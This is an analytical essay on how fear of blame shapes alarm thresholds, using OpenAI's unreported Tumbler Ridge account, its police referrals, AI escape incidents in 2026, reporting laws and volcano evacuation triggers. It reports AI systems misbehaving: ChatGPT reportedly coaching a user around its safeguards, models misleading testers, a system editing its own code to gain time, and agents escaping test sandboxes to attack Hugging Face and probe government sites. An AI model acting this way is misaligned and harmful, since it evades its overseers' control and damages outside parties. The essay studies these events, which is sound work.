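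OpenAI paid for the episode mainly in ridicule. It paid far more for the missed warning.

### The account OpenAI didn't report

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. The News International's *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting* (2026) says the account contained references to gun violence. Staff reviewed it, and the company banned the user. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that the company considered alerting the Canadian authorities but decided the case did not meet its threshold. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning".

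On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. Once her name was public, the company found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

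Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team and threatened regulation. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

In September, thirty school staff and students sued OpenAI and Altman, adding to seven earlier lawsuits from victims' families. Eby said the company had caused the new lawsuits by walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia then filed its own lawsuit in California, and its attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that somebody would be accountable for AI (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal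 Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

These critics make three different complaints. Some object that OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was too high. The new lawsuits also allege that executives overruled internal safety warnings (Qureshi (2026), in *Tumbler Ridge School Shooting Victims Hit OpenAI With 30 Lawsuits*). If that is true, the staff's threshold may have been fine. The third complaint is about a problem with ChatGPT itself, which calling the police more often would not fix. A journalist who obtained some of the conversations reported that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, and the federal government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

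### A lower threshold for calling the police

In 2025, OpenAI staff could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. The current rule, in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), still requires an "imminent and credible risk", but users no longer have to mention a target, a method and a time before staff can conclude that the risk is real. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

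In the simple model's terms, OpenAI has lowered its alarm threshold. O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the shooting, says the company had started revising its criteria several months earlier, so blame for the shooting may not explain the change. If so, OpenAI could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the stricter rule, but the letter doesn't say whether it did.

We should also be a little sceptical of the claim that OpenAI would report the same account today. Everyone who now reads those conversations knows what their author did, and hindsight bias makes the danger look more obvious than it was. A better test would be to mix her account with several hundred others that OpenAI banned for violent content, remove the names, and ask reviewers who don't know the case which ones they would report. Even if they chose hers, nobody knows whether the police would have prevented an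 attack that was still eight months away.

### What happens to people OpenAI reports

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company has given no earlier figure for comparison and has not said how many referrals led to charges or proved mistaken. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to including those numbers.

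OpenAI also publishes how often governments ask it for data. Emergency requests rose from 10 in the second half of 2025 to 28 in the first half of 2026. Routine requests for information such as account details grew about as fast, from 224 to 620. Since these requests come from the authorities, they can't show whether OpenAI itself became quicker to report people.

In one case, OpenAI's report to the FBI looks well founded. A 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. After OpenAI reported him, the police found that he had also been sending her threatening messages. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

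A Brazilian case is harder to judge. After another tip from OpenAI, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer on June 19, believing he planned to kill his eight-year-old son by the next day. They found a rope tied in a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, and the officer in charge said everything OpenAI had reported proved true. The farmer denies any such plan, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag. In September the investigation was still open and prosecutors had not charged him, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026). He was released because the investigation was taking too long, according to Demirel's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi* (2026), so his release doesn't show that the alarm was false.

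His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police, too, received only the user's messages. Without the replies, an investigator can't tell whether a user was answering the chatbot's questions or playing along with a story.

Mistakes are inevitable when a company screens this many people. Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning a killing. A very good review process might catch 45 of them and wrongly flag only one in 100,000 of the other users. It would still report about 5,000 harmless people, so 99% of its reports would be false alarms. If the police could prevent half of the 45 killings, there would be about 220 mistaken reports for each life saved. That might be acceptable if each one led to a short visit from an officer. If each led to 54 days in custody, innocent people would spend a total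 of about 33 years in custody for each life saved. OpenAI's real figures must be very different, since it reports only about 200 people a quarter, but the right threshold still depends heavily on what the police do with a report.

虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) warns that users who fear being reported may stop confiding in ChatGPT, which would hide some of the people who most need help. It compares this to a therapist's conflict between keeping a patient's secrets and warning a potential victim. It also notes that American law allows companies to disclose data in an emergency but doesn't set a standard for when they should.

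Public complaints about over-reporting are scarce, and the Brazilian lawyer's is the clearest. Mistakes may still be common, because a needless police visit affects only one household, which may be too embarrassed to mention it, whereas a needless evacuation inconveniences a whole town. OpenAI therefore has little to fear from a false alarm, but since February it has had a great deal to fear from a missed warning. In the simple model, this lowers the company's threshold for reporting, as the threat of prison would lower an Italian seismologist's threshold for issuing a warning. It is impossible to judge whether OpenAI's threshold is already too low until the company publishes what happened to the people it reported.

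Other companies also have to decide when to report users to the police. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two users of its chatbot Claude to the police within six weeks, one for allegedly threatening its chief executive, and that it has published no threshold for doing so.

### Whether people worried about AI have cried wolf

At the end of 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing new systems, no catastrophe followed, and people were starting to discount the warnings.

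An advocate who doubted this searched for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false and asked for examples on Twitter, but nobody sent one that qualified. Critics often cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but it gave no date for a disaster. They also cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that year that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong before 2043.

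The search did find some poor judgement. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, arguing that they might threaten humanity's existence if they went badly wrong. Meta had already trained a model above that limit and let anyone download it. The protest group StopAI reportedly went further, claiming on its website that any model of that size could cause human extinction, and later removed the claim.

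The search was informal, and the person who ran it wanted the charge to be wrong. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them sympathetic, and the standard of proof excluded anyone whose warnings had been alarming but vague. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, refuses to say when it will happen. This keeps him from being caught in a failed prediction, but it also prevents anyone from checking his record, which listeners may reasonably hold against him.

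Still, people can call for a precaution without predicting a disaster. A run of safe releases barely counts against an expert who thinks each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If she thinks the chance is 50%, her estimate implies only a 3% chance of five safe generations in a row, so if we see five, we should stop trusting her estimates. The uneventful releases so far are a good reason to discount people who were confident that a particular model would be disastrous, but not those who thought disaster was unlikely and still worth guarding against. Katja Grace would tolerate many honest false alarms for the same reason.

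A broader version of the charge is that people panic about every new technology. Victorian doctors worried that train journeys drove passengers mad, and in 2008 a man sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. But the doctors weren't predicting human extinction, and physicists overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe. Many AI researchers do think that AI could cause human extinction, and although they may be wrong, mistaken fears about railways don't show that they are.

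People can take warnings less seriously even when earlier ones were mostly accurate, because they may misjudge how common false alarms are, as they do with tornadoes. Someone who remembers GPT-2 only as the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release may discount OpenAI's next warning, regardless of what the company actually wrote in 2019.

### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think a single early alarm can be enough to cause this. In *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they name the problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises the first alarm about AI, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Experts rightly dismiss that alarm, but then dismiss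 the same concern out of habit when the technology improves and the concern becomes reasonable.

One sincere false alarm is enough to make people dismiss later warnings, unlike in Aesop's fable, where the boy lies repeatedly. The experts who dismissed the false alarm were right to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares think this has already happened with deception. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude misled the people testing them, and an AI system from the company Sakana tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. People used to say they would treat such behaviour as a warning, but the systems were too weak to do much harm, and researchers got used to it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments shouldn't wait for a frightening incident to persuade everyone.

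The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few examples. Researchers may have reacted calmly to those incidents because they were minor, not because of earlier false alarms. One of the examples counts against the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares quote instructions in which Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to treat its own consciousness as an open question. If ridicule of Lemoine had closed the subject, we would expect Anthropic to have told Claude to deny being conscious.

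The GPT-2 case doesn't fit the theory very well either. People mocked OpenAI for raising an early alarm about a weak model, but the company still withheld a model and paused training in 2026. Canadian ministers also took ChatGPT's dangers seriously within two weeks of the shooting, despite years of jokes about overblown AI warnings, but they were responding to eight deaths. The Lemoine effect, if it is real, would matter most for a danger that has not yet killed anyone. Researchers could test for it by showing experts the same new evidence of such a danger, reminding only half of them of an earlier false alarm, and comparing how seriously the two groups take the evidence.

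## Does fear of blame speed or delay escalation over AI dangers?

A warning about a dangerous AI model often starts with a researcher who notices something odd. To have much effect, it has to reach an executive who can stop the work, and it may then go to a regulator or a head of government. Any of these people can pass the warning on or drop it, and they have different things to lose. In the table, "documented" means that somebody has publicly suffered the loss, and "inferred" means that the loss is a guess based on the job or on other hazards.

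| Decision-maker | Personal cost of a false alarm | Personal cost of a missed warning |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory researcher | Dismissal (documented, but the reason is disputed); annoyed colleagues (inferred) | A bad conscience and little else (inferred) |
| Company executive | Ridicule (documented over GPT-2); impatient investors (inferred) | Lawsuits (documented after Tumbler Ridge); loss of the post (inferred) |
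| Regulator | Accusations of holding companies back (inferred) | An inquiry or dismissal (inferred) |
| Head of government | Blame for losing ground to China or for falling share prices (inferred) | Lost votes (inferred) |

Researchers seem to have the weakest reason to speak up. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. After a disaster, people would probably blame those leaders before any one of the many researchers who might have noticed something. If a researcher's blame for a false alarm (F) is 1 and her blame for a missed warning (M) is 0.5, and she considers only blame, she stays quiet until she is 67% sure the danger is real.

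Executives have more to fear from a missed warning. Inaction can also hurt them before any disaster, because worried staff may resign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Like the outcry over arsenic in drinking water, the threat of resignations lowers executives' threshold for acting.

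### OpenAI slows down in August

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, found a way out of a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20, stopped it, and paused some training for two weeks.

The company then slowed down over a danger it was less sure of. On August 7 it said it would delay a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" ability in cyberattacks. At that level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason before. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero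 Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that its tests supported the Critical rating.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the company's monitoring system flags a likely serious breach and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. A researcher who stops work under that rule has less reason to fear blame for a false alarm, because she can show that she followed it.

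Axios's headline said OpenAI had blinked first, as if it had lost a contest. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, its main rival, Anthropic, had published a report saying that Anthropic would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. But the Axios article quotes nobody who thought OpenAI had overreacted. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a good sign.

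Politicians mostly pushed for more action. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. The Office of Rep. Lieu publicised a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, one of several measures lawmakers wanted after the security incidents.

### A second escape and a shelved model

On September 20 another agent reached the internet during training. It was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found it could send questions to a public chatbot through the system that looks up website addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient. This criticized OpenAI for doing too little after it had already spent weeks and a good deal of money on precautions.

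The dates give a rough test of whether public blame caused the second pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, but the public learned of the escape only on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) placed the decision to halt development in the hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents that day. OpenAI's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), helps reconcile these accounts. The company stopped the affected training run first and "subsequently decided" to pause everything else.

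So nobody outside OpenAI was blaming it for this escape when it stopped the first run. By the time it announced the wider pause, it was facing stories about leaked images and attacks on government websites. Transluce, an independent research group, had also said that week that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, so OpenAI could expect outsiders to ask about those dates. It also had a practical reason to stop, since it had assumed its models couldn't reach the internet and had just learned that one could.

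On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI may not have chosen the date of the news, since The Wall Street Journal broke the story, though shelving a model would have been convenient to discuss at that meeting.

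Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so customers may have waited only about a month longer for a new model. Nobody seems to have blamed Jain or her colleagues for acting too early. If GPT-6.1 had gone on sale and broken into a hospital's computers, they would have had to explain why they had released it despite its poor results in their own tests.

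### What investors and the president made of it

Investors reacted more clearly to the idea of a slowdown than to any one pause. On September 14, after leaders of AI companies backed calls to slow development, shares of the chipmakers Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices fell 3.3% and 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The Nasdaq lost 147 points, CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported. But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explained that investors had begun to separate companies that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

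OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had no share price to show how investors judged its pauses. A bigger fall came on December 4, when Nvidia lost nearly 8% in a day. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was behind on its revenue targets, and another outlet had reported that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late (Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026)). An OpenAI executive who followed the markets that autumn had good reason to worry about sales, whether or not he feared blame.

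Trump was the most prominent critic of slowing down. He told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and said that people wanted to stop its progress because it was far ahead of China. He was attacking slowdowns in general, and Condon doesn't report him criticising OpenAI for its pause. He can't run for president again, so he would lose no votes over a disaster after he left office, while a fall in share prices would embarrass him immediately.

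Trump's administration has been more cautious in its dealings with the companies. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and to let officials approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. In September Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers. When an official asks a company to wait but doesn't order it to, the company makes the public decision and takes most of the blame if the delay proves needless. A request is therefore a fairly safe way for an official to raise an alarm, but it also makes it hard for voters to find out later what each side wanted.

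### Three dismissals

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no further details. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation.

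The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

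Nobody outside can yet say who is right. But the Hugging Face attack did happen, and the dispute is about what the three told outsiders and how, so on either account they didn't lose their jobs for a false alarm.

The effect on their former colleagues depends less on the true reason for the dismissals than on what those colleagues believe it was. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the letter says that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made people "afraid to speak". If the prospect of dismissal raises a researcher's F from 1 to 5 while her M stays at 0.5, her threshold rises from 67% to 91%. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, it hasn't given the details, so staff have to guess which conversations are safe, and a careful person would avoid more conversations than the rules require.

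But the evidence for this fear comes from the people who were dismissed, and they are arguing their own side. OpenAI could test for it by counting how many safety concerns staff raised each month before and after October, and how many they took to outside evaluators. A drop after October would be worrying unless there were also fewer incidents to report.

### The request to pause cryptography research

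In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

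They replied on December 5 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

A public alarm could do harm here. If a company announces that a widely used code is weak, criminals learn where to look before banks have replaced it. That harm is part of C, not F. Waiting is also risky, because somebody else may find the same weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few companies.

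Both the companies and the agency could be blamed. If the companies declined to pause and an attacker then used one of these weaknesses, investigators would first ask about the request. If the companies stopped work and a foreign laboratory then found the flaw, the agency would have to explain why it had asked them to stop. The agency may also have a motive unrelated to blame, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and would benefit from knowing about a weakness before others do. So far, nobody has been shown to have acted too early or too late.

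### The evidence dilemma

Regulators face a harder version of these choices because they usually know less than the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls their problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act early may impose unnecessary or ineffective rules, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

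These are the two errors from the flood example, but here nobody can supply a probability like the 10% forecast. The dilemma would exist even if officials cared only about the public. Fear of blame adds to it because there is no agreed probability to judge a decision against. An official can always defend waiting by saying, usually correctly, that the evidence was not yet in, but if she acts, she can't show that she needed to.

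That excuse is weaker after a frightening incident. It probably still held in June 2026, but by September an official would have had to explain why the Hugging Face attack and dozens of smaller incidents were not enough to justify action. The same incidents also gave officials better reasons to act, so an official who became stricter that summer may have feared blame or may have learned from the incidents.

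The dilemma also depends on who holds the evidence. Most of what the public knows about the escapes comes from OpenAI's reports, METR's investigation and a few outside groups such as Transluce. If researchers become afraid to talk to evaluators, regulators will wait longer for evidence and find it easier to justify doing nothing.

### What a duty to report changes

A law can make it riskier for developers to stay silent about a danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

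Without such a law, an executive who keeps an incident quiet faces consequences only if someone finds out and objects. The law makes that silence an offence even if the incident did no lasting damage. Suppose a needless report costs a company $100,000 in legal fees and staff time, and failing to report a real incident brings a $1 million fine. If the state always discovers unreported incidents, the company lowers its expected costs by reporting any incident that has more than a 9% chance of meeting the legal definition. If the state discovers only one in ten, the threshold rises to 50%. Reporting a real incident may also bring an investigation, and if the company expects the investigation to cost more than the likely fine, it has no financial reason to report.

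The fines are small for such large companies. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. An executive probably has more to fear from a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer discovering that the company broke the law.

New York's three-day deadline should produce more false alarms than California's fifteen-day one, even if nobody becomes more fearful. After three days a company often won't know whether an agent did something dangerous or a monitoring tool made a mistake, while after fifteen it may have ruled the danger out. OpenAI publicly disclosed the September 20 escape after five days. If both laws had been in force and had covered the escape, reporting it to both states that day would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

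Companies might protect themselves by reporting everything, and banking gives some reason to expect this. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models banks that must report suspicious payments and pay fines for the ones they miss. When the fines are too high, the banks report so many harmless payments that investigators can't pick out the criminal ones. The danger looks smaller for AI, at least for now. American financial institutions file millions of such reports a year, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and an agency could read a few hundred reports about them.

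Under-reporting may be the bigger problem, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face attack met neither condition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, applies "in some cases" to models used only inside the company. OpenAI was still training or testing the models that escaped in 2026.

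SB 53 also forbids companies from punishing employees responsible for assessing these risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. The law therefore reduces a researcher's F if she goes to the attorney general, but may not help her if she takes the same concern to an evaluator her company hired to look into it.

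### Telling blame from money and rivalry

The evidence that competition affects these decisions is much better than the evidence about blame, because the companies have put it in writing. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 and discussed in its new policy what might happen if one developer paused while others continued. AI News reported that OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said in December that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed that all developers follow shared rules.

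A company loses sales and time whenever it pauses, whether or not the danger was real, while blame for a false alarm comes only if it wasn't. If K is the executive's personal loss from pausing, F the blame for a false alarm and M the blame for a missed warning, he does better by pausing when the probability of danger, p, is greater than (K+F)/(F+M). With F at 3, M at 7 and K at 2, his threshold is 50%. But it would also be 50% if K were zero and he feared both kinds of blame equally. An outsider who saw only that he waited for even odds couldn't tell whether he was worried about money or about blame for a false alarm.

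One way to separate them is to see what happens when rivals pause too. That should remove much of K and lower the first executive's threshold towards 30%, without changing the second's. Sam Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, which suggests he was thinking about competition. The test is imperfect because a pause that everyone joins is also harder to ridicule.

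Money can also be a reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that Altman was discussing a pause while OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Stopping a training run can free chips for customers, and a company about to sell shares may prefer a short pause to another embarrassing incident. But OpenAI's first pause followed an attack on another company, and a shortage of chips doesn't explain why it spent so much on isolation and monitoring.

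There is little direct evidence of anyone's motives. No public record shows the people making these decisions saying what they fear, as the 1976 swine flu memo and Bertolaso's telephone call before L'Aquila do. Judging from incentives, fear of blame probably makes executives quicker to act once an incident is public, and researchers slower to take a concern outside the company. It could push regulators and heads of government either way. The July and September pauses are weak tests of early action because both followed a real escape. The August delay to Astra is a better test, since OpenAI acted on something it couldn't rule out. But it did so less than three weeks after discovering the Hugging Face attack, when a second missed warning would have been especially hard to explain.

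## Which institutions can change who bears the blame?

If a town should be evacuated at a 1% chance of flooding but its official waits until 30% for fear of blame, telling her to be braver probably won't help for long. An institution can narrow the gap by changing what she loses after a false alarm (F), what she loses after a missed warning (M), or the chance that anyone holds her to account (s). Governments, aid agencies and AI companies have tried most of the obvious ways of doing this, but hardly anyone has measured whether officials then timed their decisions better.

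### A threshold for evacuating Vesuvius

One way to change who bears the blame is to agree on a trigger, a condition that requires a specified action as soon as it is met. Marzocchi and Woo worked one out in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (2009) for the "red zone" around Vesuvius, which Italy plans to evacuate before an eruption.

A three-month evacuation would cost about €8,000 a person. The authorities had offered €30,000 to any family willing to leave the zone for good, or about €8,600 a person. A long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implies paying about €860,000 for each life saved, which was rounded down to €800,000 as the value of a life. The calculation also assumed that an evacuation would save the life of one resident in ten, because clouds of hot gas and ash would cover only 10% to 20% of the area and some people wouldn't leave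 in time.

For every 100 residents, an evacuation costs €800,000 and, if the volcano erupts, saves ten lives, valued at a total of €8 million. The cost-loss ratio is 10%, so officials should evacuate once the chance of an eruption passes 10%. But €800,000 per life is the lowest value Marzocchi and Woo consider reasonable, and at €5 million per life the threshold falls to 1.6%. People can argue about any of these numbers years before an eruption, when nobody's job depends on the answer.

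Without a rule, scientists have reason to hold back. Marzocchi and Woo point out that no scientist wants to be accused of causing a false alarm without full evidence. They add that a scientist who gave no warning before an eruption can say afterward that she was trained to be sure before speaking. In emergency exercises near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists called for an evacuation only when an eruption was already fairly likely.

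Suppose a rule requires evacuation when the chance of an eruption is above 10%, and people blame an official only a tenth as much for an error if she followed the rule. Her blame is normally 3 for a needless evacuation (F) and 7 for a missed eruption (M). When the chance is above 10%, she would get 0.3 for a needless evacuation and 7 for a missed eruption, so she would evacuate at any chance over 4%. When the chance is below 10%, she would get 3 for a needless evacuation and 0.7 for a missed eruption, so she would evacuate only if the chance were over 81%. She therefore follows the rule in both cases.

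An official above the threshold may still want to wait for the next bulletin, in case the danger has peaked. Marzocchi and Woo advise her to evacuate immediately if

extra share of residents left behind by waiting > odds that the danger will fall × C/L.

If the danger is as likely to fall as to rise, the odds of a fall are 1, and waiting is a mistake if it would leave more than an extra 10% of residents in the zone when the volcano erupts. If the danger is four times as likely to rise, the odds are 0.25 and the limit is 2.5%. Roads around Naples could easily jam, so they think officials should usually order the evacuation as soon as the chance of an eruption passes the threshold.

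A rule also commits officials to some missed warnings. Only about one eruption in ten would be big enough to threaten the "yellow zone" further out. Even if an eruption were certain, evacuating that zone would be worthwhile only if it would save the lives of more than 10% of residents, which Marzocchi and Woo think unlikely. At €5 million a life, the threshold would be 1.6%, so the answer depends heavily on the value placed on a life, and they call the value they used a minimum. A mayor in the yellow zone might also find the rule hard to follow with ash already in the sky.

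### The earthquake commission's protocols

After the L'Aquila earthquake, Guido Bertolaso, who had ordered the meeting to reassure people, appointed ten geoscientists from nine countries, including Marzocchi, to an advisory panel called the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), the commission found that nobody had a formal way of turning earthquake probabilities into actions. It recommended agreeing on several actions of different severity, each with its own probability threshold, and justifying the thresholds by weighing costs against benefits.

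The commission also wanted an independent panel of experts to meet regularly, not only in crises, and to assess predictions from outsiders. In March 2009 such a panel could have answered Giampaolo Giuliani's radon prediction without a special meeting. But the panel would report directly to the head of civil protection, who was then Bertolaso. The commission's recommendation to publish probabilities continuously looks like a better safeguard, because an official can't easily announce that there is no danger while her own website shows that the danger has risen tenfold.

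Earthquake probabilities stay low even after a thousandfold increase, so a protocol whose only action is evacuation will almost never call for it. *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Woo, 2017) lists cheaper actions, such as holding an earthquake drill, surveying damaged buildings, keeping people out of the weakest ones, and curtailing dangerous industrial work. For each action, officials multiply the earthquake probability by the loss the action would prevent, then divide by the action's cost. They put the result in one of five bands, from below 1 to above 10, and a colour code shows how confident they can be that the action is worthwhile.

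The bands are coarse because the inputs are imprecise. Woo thinks that both the probability and the ratio of loss to cost could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Consider a drill that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent. One model gives a probability of 0.45% for L'Aquila just before the earthquake, which makes the drill's expected benefit 4.5 times its cost. A standard model gives 0.01%, which makes the expected benefit a tenth of the cost. Even with a protocol, experts would still have to choose which forecast to believe in the middle of a crisis.

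### Promises by AI companies

AI companies call their triggers if-then commitments. If a model reaches a specified ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company must add specified safeguards. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. In that policy, Anthropic also committed to pause if it couldn't add the safeguards in time.

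Anthropic's policy partly worked. In May 2025 the company introduced its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause but kept its existing safeguards.

Anthropic dropped it partly because the company often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic took the precautions anyway in such cases, but found the evidence too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act.

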